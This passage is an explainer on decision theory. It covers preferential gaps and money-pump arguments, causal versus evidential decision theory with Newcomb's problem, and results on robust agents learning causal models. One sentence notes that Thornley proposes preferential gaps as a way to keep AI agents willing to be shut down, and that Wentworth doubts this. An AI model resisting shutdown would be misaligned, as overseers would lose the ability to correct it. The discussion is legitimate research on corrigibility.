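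The distinction matters in practice because of this insensitivity to small changes. As *Money-Pump Arguments* points out, merely relabelling an expected utility maximiser's indifferences as gaps would make the agent no easier to exploit. Savage also found indifferences and gaps hard to tell apart. According to *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009), he chose to work with the relation "is not preferred to", which holds in at least one direction between any two options. But for Maya this relation isn't transitive. She doesn't prefer the improved law contract to the orchestra, or the orchestra to the original law contract, yet she prefers the improved law contract to the original.

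The small-improvement test assumes Transitivity. Without it, we can say only that Maya violates either Completeness or Transitivity, as in Fishburn's example of $35, $36 and a gamble. In *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, Raleigh shows that someone who assumes Completeness can use the same example to conclude that Transitivity fails. So the test supports gaps only if we have an independent reason to keep Transitivity. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) add that examples like Maya's need not show any obstacle to rational choice. If she has a gap, she can take either contract without passing over one she prefers.

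Maya will sign one of the contracts, but this doesn't show that she ranked it at least as high as the other. Completeness therefore can't be defended, as it often is, by saying that everyone has to choose in the end. Another objection to the axiom is that nobody could store a ranking of every possible pair. Gustafsson answers that an agent needs only a procedure that would produce a ranking if it compared the options, just as a calculator can add numbers without storing every sum. Maya's case is harder for him to answer, because she has compared the options and still has no ranking.

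Her preferences might instead be indeterminate, meaning that she either prefers one of the contracts or is indifferent, but there is no fact about which. Gustafsson argues that the money pump for Transitivity still works against indeterminate preferences, provided that rationality requires preferences to be complete.

### Several utility functions at once

No single utility function can represent Maya's preferences. It would have to give the orchestra the same utility as both law contracts, but she prefers one contract to the other. Two functions can represent her preferences if we say that she prefers one option to another when it scores at least as high on both and higher on at least one.

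| Option | Function 1 | Function 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 | 4 |
| Law less $20 | 9.9 | 3.9 |
| Orchestra | 6 | 9 |
| Teaching | 7 | 6 |
| Even chance of law or orchestra | 8 | 6.5 |

Both utility functions rank the law contract above the same contract with $20 less pay, so Maya prefers the higher-paying one. The functions rank law and the orchestra in opposite orders, even when the law contract pays $20 less, so she has a preferential gap between the orchestra and either version of the law contract.

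In 1962 Aumann showed that an agent with incomplete preferences that satisfy the other axioms still has a utility function that gives a higher expected utility to any lottery it prefers. However, this function also ranks pairs between which the agent has a gap, so we can't recover the preferences from it. A set of functions solves this problem. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that if preferences satisfy Transitivity, Independence and a form of Continuity, there is a set U of utility functions such that

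L ≽ M if and only if EU_u(L) ≥ EU_u(M) for every u in U.

If the preferences are also complete, one function is enough, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

In the table, Maya prefers an even chance of law or the orchestra to teaching, since it scores higher on both functions, yet she prefers neither law nor the orchestra to teaching. If she gives up teaching for the gamble, she is certain to end up with something she doesn't prefer to it. This violates Negative Dominance, under which an agent should prefer one lottery to another only if it prefers some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that, over a sufficiently rich range of outcomes, incomplete preferences cannot satisfy both Negative Dominance and Independence, and proposes giving up Independence.

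*A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) uses a related conflict to argue against gaps themselves. Let a and b be two possible lives, neither better than the other for the person who lives it. Let a⁺ be a slightly better version of a that is still not better than b. We have to choose between two lotteries for two people, each decided by a fair coin.

| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
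| 1 | Both people get a | Both people get b |
| 2 | First person gets a⁺, second gets b | First person gets b, second gets a |

If we can't compare a and b, we seemingly can't compare any outcome of one lottery with any outcome of the other. Negative Dominance then implies that neither lottery is better. But lottery 2 seems better, because it improves the first person's prospects, replacing an even chance of a with an even chance of a⁺, and leaves the second person's prospects the same. Anyone who thinks some lives can't be compared has to give up one of these judgements, whereas someone who can rank a and b faces no such conflict.

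### An optional loss

Suppose Maya holds the law contract. A recruiter offers to exchange it for the orchestra contract. If she accepts, he will then offer to exchange the orchestra contract for the law contract less $20. She knows about both offers in advance.

Maya doesn't prefer law to the orchestra, so she may accept the first offer. She doesn't prefer the orchestra to law minus $20, so she may accept the second. If she accepts both, she has paid $20 for the contract she started with. But her preferences don't require her to accept either offer, whereas the professor with cyclic preferences had to pay the dean. She can keep the law contract, or accept the orchestra contract and stop there.

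This makes the scheme unreliable for the recruiter, who may end up only swapping one contract for another, so Gustafsson doesn't base his argument on it. But he thinks accepting both offers would be irrational, and he uses this judgement to build a scheme in which Maya has to pay.

### The Precaution Money Pump

Gustafsson argues that if accepting both offers is irrational, at least one of the two choices must be irrational, unless the fault lies in Maya's preferences or credences. By Decision-Tree Separability, the second choice isn't irrational, because by then the original law contract is no longer available and she has only a gap between the remaining options. So the first choice must be irrational. He also assumes that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent actually does later, so accepting the first offer is irrational even if Maya goes on to keep the orchestra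 contract.

The resulting rule of precaution is that she shouldn't give up an option if doing so might leave her with a worse version of it and can't get her anything she prefers to it. This protects her from the first recruiter. In the Precaution Money Pump, she again starts with the law contract, and a second recruiter makes her up to four offers, leaving when she accepts one.

| Node | The recruiter's offer | Where refusing may lead |
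|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pay $1 and keep law | Law less $2, or the orchestra |
| 2 | Pay $2 and keep law | The orchestra |
| 3 | Exchange law for the orchestra | Law, or the orchestra less $1 |
| 4 | Exchange law for the orchestra less $1 | Law |

At node 4 Maya has a gap between her options, so she might choose either. Refusing at node 3 might therefore leave her with the orchestra contract less $1, which is worse than the orchestra contract on offer, and can't get her anything she prefers to that offer, so under the rule she accepts. This means that at node 2 she is effectively choosing between law less $2 and the orchestra, and she might choose either because she has a gap between them. Refusing at node 1 might then leave her with law less $2, which is worse than the law less $1 on offer, and can't get her anything she prefers to that offer. So she accepts and pays $1, although she could have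 kept the law contract for free by refusing all four offers.

The argument also assumes that if a gap persists when one option is made slightly worse, it also persists under some small worsening of the other. Without this symmetry assumption, Maya might not have a gap at node 4.

One can challenge the rule of precaution without rejecting separability. Suppose Maya thinks that at node 4 she would be equally likely to choose either option. Refusing at node 3 then gives her an even chance of law or the orchestra less $1, which scores almost 8 on function 1 and 6.5 on function 2. The orchestra contract scores 6 and 9. She has a gap between the two, so the risk of losing $1 gives her no reason to accept. Gustafsson's rule does not depend on how likely she is to choose each option, and he would apply it even if she were certain that she would never choose the worse version of the orchestra contract.

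### Remembering what one turned down

The philosopher Elliott Thornley replies that agents with gaps can avoid these losses by never choosing an option that is strictly worse than one they previously turned down. If Maya exchanges law for the orchestra, she has turned down law, so she will refuse law less $20. The rule also protects her from the second recruiter. If she refuses the orchestra at node 3, she won't accept the orchestra less $1 at node 4, and if she refuses to pay $1 at node 1, she won't pay $2 at node 2. She can therefore safely refuse at node 1, and she keeps her dollar.

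Thornley's rule violates Decision-Tree Separability because it makes Maya's choice depend on expired offers. But it is easier to defend than the resolute plan of the candidate with cyclic preferences, who had to refuse a contract that he preferred at the time. Maya can follow the rule without acting against her preferences, because they leave her choice open.

The rule never requires an agent to choose against a strict preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee its options and later choices. Suppose the agent turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. Suppose also that it prefers Y to Z, but the rule forbids Y because Y is worse than X. By transitivity, Z is also worse than X. An agent with foresight would have kept X rather than end up with something worse.

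### A committee with vetoes

The AI researcher John Wentworth pictures an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee. Each member has its own utility function and can veto any trade that lowers its utility. Maya's committee would have one member for each column of her table. The first would veto exchanging the law contract for the orchestra contract, and the second would veto the reverse. No accepted trade can lower either member's utility, so no series of trades can take the committee from law to law less $20.

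Vetoes can still leave a committee's members worse off when chance decides which trades it is offered. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and David Lorell consider an agent that prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. They argue that the two members of a committee with these preferences would gain by agreeing to act on a single utility function.

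| Member | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose a fair coin decides what happens. On heads, the committee holds a mushroom pizza and can exchange it for anchovy. On tails, it holds anchovy and can exchange it for pepperoni. Before the toss, the members can agree on one of four policies.

| Policy | Result | First member's expected utility | Second member's expected utility |
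|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both trades | Mushroom or anchovy | 1 | 0.5 |
| Accept both trades | Anchovy or pepperoni | 1.5 | 1 |
| Accept only anchovy | Anchovy for certain | 2 | 0 |
| Accept only pepperoni | Mushroom or pepperoni | 0.5 | 1.5 |

If each member has a veto, the committee refuses both trades, because the second member objects to anchovy and the first objects to giving it up. Both members would do better if the committee accepted both trades, which together replace an even chance of mushroom with an even chance of pepperoni. The committee would then act like a single agent that ranks pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom last. Adding the members' utilities gives this ranking.

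More generally, if the members can also choose between policies by lottery, any policy they can't improve for one member without harming another maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. The proof uses a separating surface, as does the proof of de Finetti's theorem.

Thornley's rule doesn't prevent the committee's loss, because whichever way the coin lands, the committee keeps a pizza that isn't worse than the one it turns down. We can see the mistake only by comparing whole policies before the toss.

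A contract between real committee members would also need enforcement, because one of them would want to break it after the toss. This is less of a problem for a single agent with a preference gap, because its preferences permit it to accept the trade whichever way the toss lands.

### Choosing between whole plans

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* gives a rule for such an agent that compares whole plans. It builds on *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, where Bradley (2015) argues that rationality requires neither Completeness nor Transitivity. Bradley requires only that an agent's preferences contain no cycle in which each option is at least as good as the next and at least one is strictly better. To choose, the agent discards every option worse than another, then every option exactly as good as one it has discarded, and picks any of the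 rest.

Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies this test to plans. It also excludes a plan if, at an earlier point, the agent preferred another plan that passes the test. Petersen proves that an agent following the rule never carries out a plan that is strictly worse than another it had available. The result covers losses that the agent's preferences merely permit as well as those they compel, and it extends to decisions under uncertainty. If the agent picks its favourite plan afresh at each step, the proof assumes that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. This assumption isn't needed if the agent uses backward induction.

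In the pizza example, the rule excludes refusing both trades and permits the other three policies. Each permitted policy fits a complete ranking, with anchovy at the top, in the middle or at the bottom. Refusing both trades fits no complete ranking, because mushroom would have to be at least as good as anchovy and anchovy at least as good as pepperoni, but the agent prefers pepperoni to mushroom. So once the agent settles on a permitted policy, an observer could describe everything it does in this problem with complete preferences.

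Petersen denies that this completes the agent's preferences, because those preferences permitted all three policies at the outset. A mule that can't compare hay with water may set off towards the hay, and we can then predict where it will end up, but it might equally have gone for the water. Wentworth objects that the rule only moves the completion to the start. Thornley wants to use preferential gaps to keep AI agents willing to be shut down, and Wentworth thinks that what matters for that purpose is how the agent behaves after adopting a plan.

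Wentworth seems right about a single problem that the agent fully foresees. If an agent could foresee every decision of its life, those decisions would form one such problem, and one weighted sum of its utility functions could fit its whole plan. But its preferences wouldn't determine the weights, so two agents with the same preferences could behave differently.

Real agents also meet options they didn't foresee. Suppose Maya chooses the orchestra over law, thinking her choice is final, and the law firm unexpectedly offers her its original contract less $20. Petersen extends the rule to forbid choosing anything worse than an option the agent knew it could have had. Maya must therefore refuse, as if she preferred the orchestra to law less $20. Such surprises can fill in some of the gaps in an agent's preferences, though Petersen proves that this never happens if the surprises only reveal new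 routes to options the agent already knew about.

Petersen sets a limit on how many gaps in an agent's preferences new options can fill. Suppose an agent's options fall into separate classes, and it can compare any two options within a class but none from different classes. However many new options appear, its preferences still won't settle the choice between the best options of different classes. But Maya's options don't divide up in this way. She prefers a law contract that pays an extra $1 million to either of her original offers, yet she can't compare those offers with each other. Petersen's limit therefore doesn't apply to gaps like hers, where a large enough improvement to one option would make her prefer it to the other.

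## How do counterfactuals enter a decision?

Maya and the professor knew what each offer would bring them, but most agents have to work out what would follow from their acts. The expected utility formula uses P_A(o), the probability of outcome o supposing that the agent performs act A, but includes no method for finding it. Philosophers have two main accounts of this supposition, which sometimes lead to opposite choices.

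### Two ways to suppose an act

Evidential decision theory uses Jeffrey's formula, which weights each outcome by its conditional probability given the act:

V(A) = Σ P(o | A) × U(o).

In effect, the agent imagines learning that it has performed A and revises its other credences to fit.

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposed using the probability of a counterfactual instead, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in the 1970s. If A □→ o means "if the agent did A, o would follow", the value of an act is

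C(A) = Σ P(A □→ o) × U(o).

This is causal decision theory. Lewis's version of 1981 divides the agent's uncertainty into dependency hypotheses, each of which is a full account of how the outcomes depend on what the agent does. The delivery robot has two. Either Market Street would take 15 minutes and the canal path 40, or Market Street would take 60 and the canal path 40. Lewis weights the value of the act under each hypothesis K by the agent's credence in K:

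C(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A and K).

Replacing P(K) with P(K | A) would turn this back into the evidential formula. Neal recalls in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026) that Lewis called it essential to use P(K). No act can change which dependency hypothesis is true, so on the causal view an agent shouldn't revise its credence in K when it considers an act.

Unlike the robot's choice of route, some acts are evidence about things they don't cause, and only then can the two theories disagree.

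### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case of this kind is a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already examined you and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it predicted that you would take just that box. It is right about 99 per cent of the people who take one box and 99 per cent of those who take both. You know all this, and you care only about the money.

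On the evidential formula, your choice is strong evidence of what the predictor did:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

On the causal formula, your choice can't affect the opaque box, so its chance of being full is the same whichever act you consider. Call that chance q:

- One box: q × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

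Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever q is, so the predictor's accuracy does not affect this comparison. Evidential decision theory, by contrast, favours taking one box whenever the accuracy is above 50.05 per cent.

The best argument for taking one box, known as the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument, is the record of past players. Those who took one box left with $990,000 on average, those who took both left with $11,000, and you have no reason to think you are an exception. A two-boxer can answer that the predictor gave its money to people it expected to take one box, and that nobody who faced an empty opaque box could have become rich by leaving the $1,000 behind.

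Nozick illustrated the case for taking both boxes by imagining a friend who stands behind them and can see inside. Whether the opaque box holds a million dollars or nothing, she would want you to take both. You know this without hearing from her, so you might as well do so. A one-boxer can answer that people who reason this way nearly always find the opaque box empty.

Both arguments rely on true comparisons. The argument for taking one box compares people who chose differently and mostly faced boxes with different contents, while the argument for taking both compares what one person could do with the boxes as they are. The second comparison seems closer to what a choice is about, but someone who acts on it can expect to leave with only $1,000. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) cites a 2009 survey in which 31.4 per cent of philosophers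 favoured two boxes and 21.3 per cent favoured one.

### What counts as an independent state?

Savage's theorem requires states that don't depend on the agent's acts. In Newcomb's problem, we can draw up the states in two ways.

| Act | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

| Act | Prediction is right | Prediction is wrong |
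|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

In the first table, your act has no causal influence on the state, because the prediction has already been made. If each column's probability is the same for both acts, taking both boxes has the higher expected payoff. In the second table, the state is statistically independent of your act, because the prediction is right 99 per cent of the time whichever act you choose. Savage's formula now gives $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. But the state in this table depends causally on your act, because once the prediction has been made, your act helps determine whether it is right.

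Requiring independent states therefore doesn't settle the matter until we specify which kind of independence we mean. Everitt and colleagues make the same point about P_A, which Savage's formula needs as an input and either theory can supply. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms don't settle the matter either, because a one-boxer and a two-boxer may rank every lottery over sums of money identically and disagree only about which lottery each act amounts to.

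### Observing, intervening and looking back

Causal models give "if the agent did A" a precise meaning. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the version that most researchers now use. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) defines a structural causal model as a set of four things:

- exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model
- endogenous variables, whose values the model explains
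- a function for each endogenous variable, which fixes its value from other variables
- a probability distribution over the exogenous variables

The robot's log makes a small example. A dispatcher used to choose the route after hearing a report about the stalls, which was sometimes wrong. The equations are

Street := f₁(ε₁)
Route := f₂(Street, ε₂)
Time := f₃(Street, Route).

ε₁ stands for whatever brings the stallholders out, and ε₂ for the accidents that affect the report. The sign := marks the direction of causation. The state of the street influences the route, but sending the robot elsewhere doesn't move the stalls. We can draw the model as a graph with arrows from Street to Route, from Street to Time and from Route to Time.

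Suppose we have records for 200 mornings, and someone later added the state of the street for the mornings when the robot took the canal route.

| Route | Street clear | Street blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market Street | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Canal path | 45 | 55 | 100 |
| Both | 140 | 60 | 200 |

If we read only that the robot took Market Street one morning, the probability that it arrived in 15 minutes is 95/100 = 0.95. Here we are observing the route, which is a clue to what the dispatcher had heard.

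If we send the robot down Market Street ourselves, without any report, the route is no longer a clue. Pearl writes this as do(Route = Market Street). We delete the equation for Route, set the variable to Market Street, and leave the other equations alone. In the graph, this removes the arrow into Route. The probabilities become

P(Street, Time | do(Market Street)) = P(Street) × P(Time | Street, Market Street),

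with P(Street) where observing would have put P(Street | Market Street). The street is clear on 140 of 200 mornings, so the chance of a 15-minute journey is 0.7.

Now take one particular morning, when the dispatcher chose the canal. How long would Market Street have taken that day? Pearl's method has three steps:

1. Abduction. We use what happened to revise the probabilities of the exogenous variables. The dispatcher's choice suggests a bad report, and the street was clear on only 45 of the 100 canal mornings.
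2. Action. We replace the equation for Route with Market Street, as in an intervention.
3. Prediction. We work out the journey time from the revised probabilities. The chance of 15 minutes is 0.45.

If the robot had also passed the end of Market Street and seen stalls, abduction would leave only the mornings when the street was blocked, and the answer would be 60 minutes for certain.

With the robot's utilities of 10, 8 and 0, the three answers give Market Street expected utilities of 9.5, 7 and 4.5. A causal decision theorist facing a one-shot decision needs the second kind of probability, updated on any evidence already available. If the dispatcher has just called to say the street is clear, the robot should update on the call before comparing the routes. An evidential decision theorist uses P(o | A), but can't take it straight from the raw frequency in the log, because the robot knows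 it has received no report today.

Judgments of regret and blame require the third kind. A manager who wants to know whether the dispatcher was wrong to choose the canal that morning should compare the canal's utility of 8 with 4.5, which makes the choice look good. Using 9.5, the figure for mornings when the dispatcher chose Market Street, would make a sensible choice look like a mistake. An agent needs the same calculation to learn from a past case by asking how another act would have turned out.

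Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, reads causal decision theory as comparing average results across a population, and proposes that agents should maximise their own counterfactual utility instead. Suppose smoking would benefit 60 per cent of people and harm the other 40. If everyone goes by the average, everyone smokes and 40 per cent are harmed, whereas all would do well if they knew how smoking would affect them and chose accordingly. But an agent rarely knows its own case so exactly, and a causal decision theorist who uses all the available evidence already goes beyond the average.

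### Newcomb's problem as a causal graph

We can draw Newcomb's problem as a similar graph. A hidden state s, whatever the predictor detected in you, influences both your act and the contents of the opaque box. Everitt and colleagues write the two theories' probabilities for an outcome o and act a as

P(o | a) = Σ P(o | s, a) × P(s | a) (evidential)
P(o | do(a)) = Σ P(o | s, a) × P(s) (causal).

The do-operator removes the arrow from s to your act, so the probability of s is the same whichever act you consider. The graph makes the disagreement precise but doesn't resolve it, because an evidential decision theorist can accept every arrow and still hold that you should choose using P(s | a).

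Everitt and colleagues also describe a case that is harder for evidential decision theory. A parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and causes unpleasant symptoms. Someone hands you a kitten. Petting it would be pleasant and can't give you the parasite, but people who pet kittens are more likely to be infected. Evidential decision theory seems to recommend leaving the kitten alone, because petting it would be evidence that you are infected. In an older version, the smoking lesion, a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, and smoking itself is harmless.

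The usual reply, called the "tickle defence", is that the parasite can make you pet the kitten only by making you want to. Once you notice that desire, you already have the evidence that you have the parasite, and petting the kitten adds no more. So evidential decision theory recommends petting it after all.

Neal argues that the defence doesn't cover every case. Suppose everyone wants to smoke and has the same beliefs about it, and the lesion works by inclining people towards causal decision theory. Then your desires don't reveal whether you have the lesion, but your decision itself is evidence of whether you do. Neal thinks you should still smoke, since abstaining wouldn't remove the lesion. He grants that this is an intuitive judgement which an evidential decision theorist might not share.

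### Newcomb's problem in 2026

Neal tries to settle the dispute by asking how a predictor could work in practice. The predictor might sort people into categories, such as graduates with high blood pressure, and predict whatever most people in that category have done. With present technology, this could be well over 50.05 per cent accurate.

In a genuine Newcomb problem, your choice must remain evidence about the prediction given everything else you know. Neal discusses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger that fails this condition. In it, a predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She knows that nearly all such students take both boxes, so she can infer that the opaque box is empty. Her own choice then gives her no further evidence about the prediction, and she should take both boxes under both theories.

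To show that it can, Neal describes an impersonal version in which the predictor doesn't examine you. It fills everyone's opaque box if most people would take one box, and nobody's if most would take both. You know that either 60 or 40 per cent of people would take one box, and you consider the two equally likely. If you see yourself as typical, your choice is a sample of one from the population, so taking one box raises your credence in the 60 per cent figure from 0.5 to 0.6. The evidential values are then $600,000 for one box and $401,000 for both.

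Neal thinks you should clearly take both boxes here, because your choice has no more effect on other people's habits than smoking has on the lesion. He applies the same reasoning when the predictor examines you and sorts you into a category. A committed one-boxer can accept the parallel and take one box in both problems, so the argument will mainly persuade people who share Neal's intuition about the simpler problem.

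Neal changes his verdict when predictions are nearly perfect. He argues that a predictor could achieve such accuracy only by simulating each person's thoughts. If a mind is defined by what a system does rather than what it is made of, as functionalists hold, the simulation would be conscious and couldn't tell that it was a simulation. You might therefore be the simulation, in which case your choice would cause the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. Suppose you give this a credence of 1/2 and care about what the real participant wins. Taking one box then has an expected gain of $500,000 and an expected cost of $500, so causal decision theory recommends it too. If Neal is right, a causal decision theorist who knows that the predictor is 99 per cent accurate still needs to know how it achieves that accuracy before deciding.

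Sjölander looks for a measure of success that doesn't presuppose causal or evidential decision theory. He imagines a policymaker who can set everyone's decision theory, perhaps through education, and asks which theory would bring the highest average winnings. In his model, people's decision theory may influence the prediction, for example through their eye movements or body language. Let Δ be the increase in the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing if the policymaker gives everyone causal rather than evidential decision theory. If the agents' beliefs are accurate and the predictor is good enough for evidential agents to take one box, causal agents win $1,000 more from the transparent box but, on average, Δ × $1,000,000 less from the opaque one, so they come out ahead only if Δ is below 0.001.

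This explains why both sides can feel that the numbers support them. But the policymaker intervenes before the prediction, while you choose after it. A causal decision theorist can agree that becoming a one-boxer before the examination would be profitable, and still take both boxes afterwards.

### What must a robust agent know about causes?

Whichever theory is right, an agent that acts well in changing circumstances seems to need some knowledge of what causes what. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that if an agent's regret is low under all of a large set of shifts in its environment, we can reconstruct an approximate causal model of that environment from the agent's choices. Regret is the amount by which the agent's expected utility falls short of the best available. A shift sets variables to particular values or alters them according to a rule,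 either with certainty or with some probability.

If an agent has zero regret, we can infer the causal graph and the probabilities exactly from its choices, for every variable that influences its utility. If its regret is small, the errors in the inferred probabilities grow in proportion to the regret, and we may miss weak causal links. Conversely, an agent with a good approximate model can find low-regret choices.

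The reconstruction looks for points at which the agent switches from one act to another. Suppose we know the robot's utilities but not its credences. It should take Market Street whenever its credence that the street is clear exceeds 0.8. We tell it that the council will remove any stalls with probability c and otherwise leave the street as it is, and we raise c until the robot switches from the canal. If it switches at c = 1/3, its credence p that the street is clear without the council's help must satisfy

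1/3 + 2/3 × p = 0.8,

so p = 0.7. Next we tell it that the council has ordered a festival, and it switches at 0.6, which gives p = 0.5. When the council has banned festivals, it switches at 0.2, which gives p = 0.75. So the robot treats festivals as a cause of stalls. A correlation between the two wouldn't be enough for it to choose well. In a town where stalls attracted festivals, ordering a festival would bring out no stalls, and the robot should still switch at 1/3.

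The theorem has several assumptions:

- The agent's act doesn't affect the parts of the environment that matter to its utility, as the robot's choice doesn't affect the stalls.
- At least some changes to the environment alter which choice is best.
- The agent knows which shift has occurred.
- The environment isn't one of a few finely tuned exceptions, in which a variable changes without ever affecting expected utility.

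Richens and Everitt also calculate regret with the do-operator by treating the agent's policy as an intervention. Their result therefore assumes the causal way of scoring acts and can't be used to defend it against the evidential one.

When Richens and Everitt write that a robust agent "must have learned" a causal model, they mean that its choices across all the shifts contain the same information as the model. The robot might store a graph, but a table listing the right route for every possible shift would also satisfy the theorem. The theorem also doesn't imply that training will produce such an agent. If the training data don't show whether festivals cause stalls or stalls cause festivals, no training method can make the robot reliable under both kinds of change. Real systems may also need to cope with far fewer shifts than the theorem requires. Richens and Everitt expect an agent robust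 to a smaller set of shifts to have learned some causal facts, though not the whole model.

Later papers relax some of the assumptions. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the theorem to agents whose acts change their environment, such as a factory robot that moves objects. *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), a shorter paper on the same work, covers only agents that always choose optimally. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that isn't told which environment it is in. If two environments look the same at some point but call for different acts, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must have something in its memory that distinguishes them.

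*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the assumption of low regret on every test with low regret on average, and allows the agent to choose at random. If the agent observes its environment fully and pursues goals that involve repeated attempts at the same action, Nayebi can approximately recover the probability of each next state after each action from the agent's choices. Goals that concern only the next step don't require an accurate model. When the agent sees only part of its environment, low regret generally isn't enough to recover these probabilities. But Nayebi proves that if the agent has low average regret on prediction tests, its memory must still distinguish between histories that require clearly different predictions.

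Even perfect knowledge of these probabilities generally doesn't settle what would have happened in a past case. Suppose the robot has time to try only one of two bridges each day, and each bridge is open on half of all days. In one town, both bridges open on the same days. In another, exactly one is open each day. Either bridge gives a 50 per cent chance of getting across in both towns, so the robot can choose as well as possible without knowing which town it is in. But if it tries the east bridge and finds it closed, it can't tell whether the west bridge would have been better, because that bridge would also have been closed in the first town but open in the second.

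## Can sure-loss arguments decide between theories of counterfactuals?

People who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem usually leave with less than those who take one, but they don't lose money by playing. A causal decision theorist expects the opaque box to be empty, so he wouldn't pay more than $1,000 to play. Causal decision theory would face a stronger objection if it told him to hand over money he could have kept, and Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe such a case in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*.

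### The box offer

A seller offers a buyer two boxes, B₁ and B₂, at $1 each. He may buy one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy.

| Her prediction | Contents of B₁ | Contents of B₂ |
|---|---|---|
| He buys B₁ | $0 | $3 |
| He buys B₂ | $3 | $0 |
| He buys nothing | $3 | $3 |

Both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75, whatever he does. He cares only about the money, and he has no coin or other random device that she can't predict.

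If he buys a box, there is a 0.75 chance that she foresaw it and left that box empty. On average he gets 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. Under evidential decision theory, which uses this figure, he should buy nothing.

On the causal view, he can't affect yesterday's prediction, so he should use the credences he has before taking his own choice into account. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be his credences that she predicted he would buy nothing, B₁ and B₂, respectively. The probability that B₁ contains money is p₀ + p₂, and for B₂ it is p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. The better box therefore has a causal expected value of at least 1/2 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, and he buys it.

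Once the buyer has paid, he treats his choice as evidence and agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty. He could have foreseen this regret, but a causal decision theorist can point out that he would also regret buying nothing. If he buys nothing, there is a 0.75 chance that both boxes are full, so either one would have earned him at least $1.25 on average. None of his three options is ratifiable, meaning that none still looks best on the causal view once he knows he will take it.

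### Outwitting the seller

The seller can profit from the box offer with any predictive accuracy above one half, given a suitable prize. This weakens the defence that nobody could predict the buyer well enough. Neal has a similar doubt about "Newcomb insurance", a sequential version of Newcomb's problem, which he thinks would require simulating the participant's thoughts. In the box offer, if the seller is right only 55 per cent of the time and uses prizes of $2.10, the better box still has a causal value of at least 5 cents, and the buyer loses 5.5 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61 per cent more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds against people. If the buyer is a deterministic program and the seller has its source code, the seller can predict it perfectly.

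The buyer would do better to choose a box by tossing a coin that the seller couldn't predict. She would then be right about his box only half the time, and he would gain 50 cents on average. But causal decision theory never requires him to toss the coin. If one box looks better, he should buy it, and if they look equally good, always buying B₁ is as acceptable as tossing. The seller can also discourage tossing by emptying both boxes if she sees him do it. Tossing would then cause a loss, so causal decision theory would forbid it.

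Joyce and others have proposed that an agent in such an unstable case should keep deliberating until its beliefs about its own choice stop changing. Leaning towards B₁ gives the buyer evidence that B₁ is empty, which makes B₂ look better, and vice versa. He reaches an equilibrium when he thinks he is equally likely to buy either box. Suppose the seller's mistakes are divided evenly between the two options the buyer doesn't take. At the equilibrium, the buyer's credence that a given box contains money is 0.5625, so each box has a causal value of about 69 cents. He is now indifferent between the boxes, but he still prefers buying to not buying. He therefore loses 25 cents on average, as before, unless the seller can't predict his final pick.

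A more promising repair replaces the buyer's single probability function with a set of them. On some, B₁ is probably empty, and on others B₂ is. If he judges each option by the function that gives it the lowest expected utility, he will buy neither box, and he will still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. But he then turns down both offers while knowing that at least one is worth $3, which no expected utility maximiser with a single probability function would do. He also gives up the unique probability function that Savage's axioms guarantee.

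### Paying to avoid the offer

In the box offer, the buyer loses only on average, and the two theories disagree about which average matters. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add a step that makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will sell the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale if the buyer pays her 20 cents. She hasn't tried to predict his answer to this offer, and he cannot commit on Monday to a choice on Tuesday.

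On Monday, he treats his purchase on Tuesday as an event to forecast. He knows that he will buy a box and that it will probably be empty, so he expects to lose 25 cents and pays the 20 cents instead. He could have refused on both days and lost nothing.

This resembles the candidate who paid the dean at the start because he couldn't trust himself later. But the candidate's preferences formed a cycle, whereas the buyer prefers more money to less. The buyer's problem is how he will choose on Tuesday. An evidential decision theorist who knew on Monday that he would follow causal decision theory on Tuesday would also pay.

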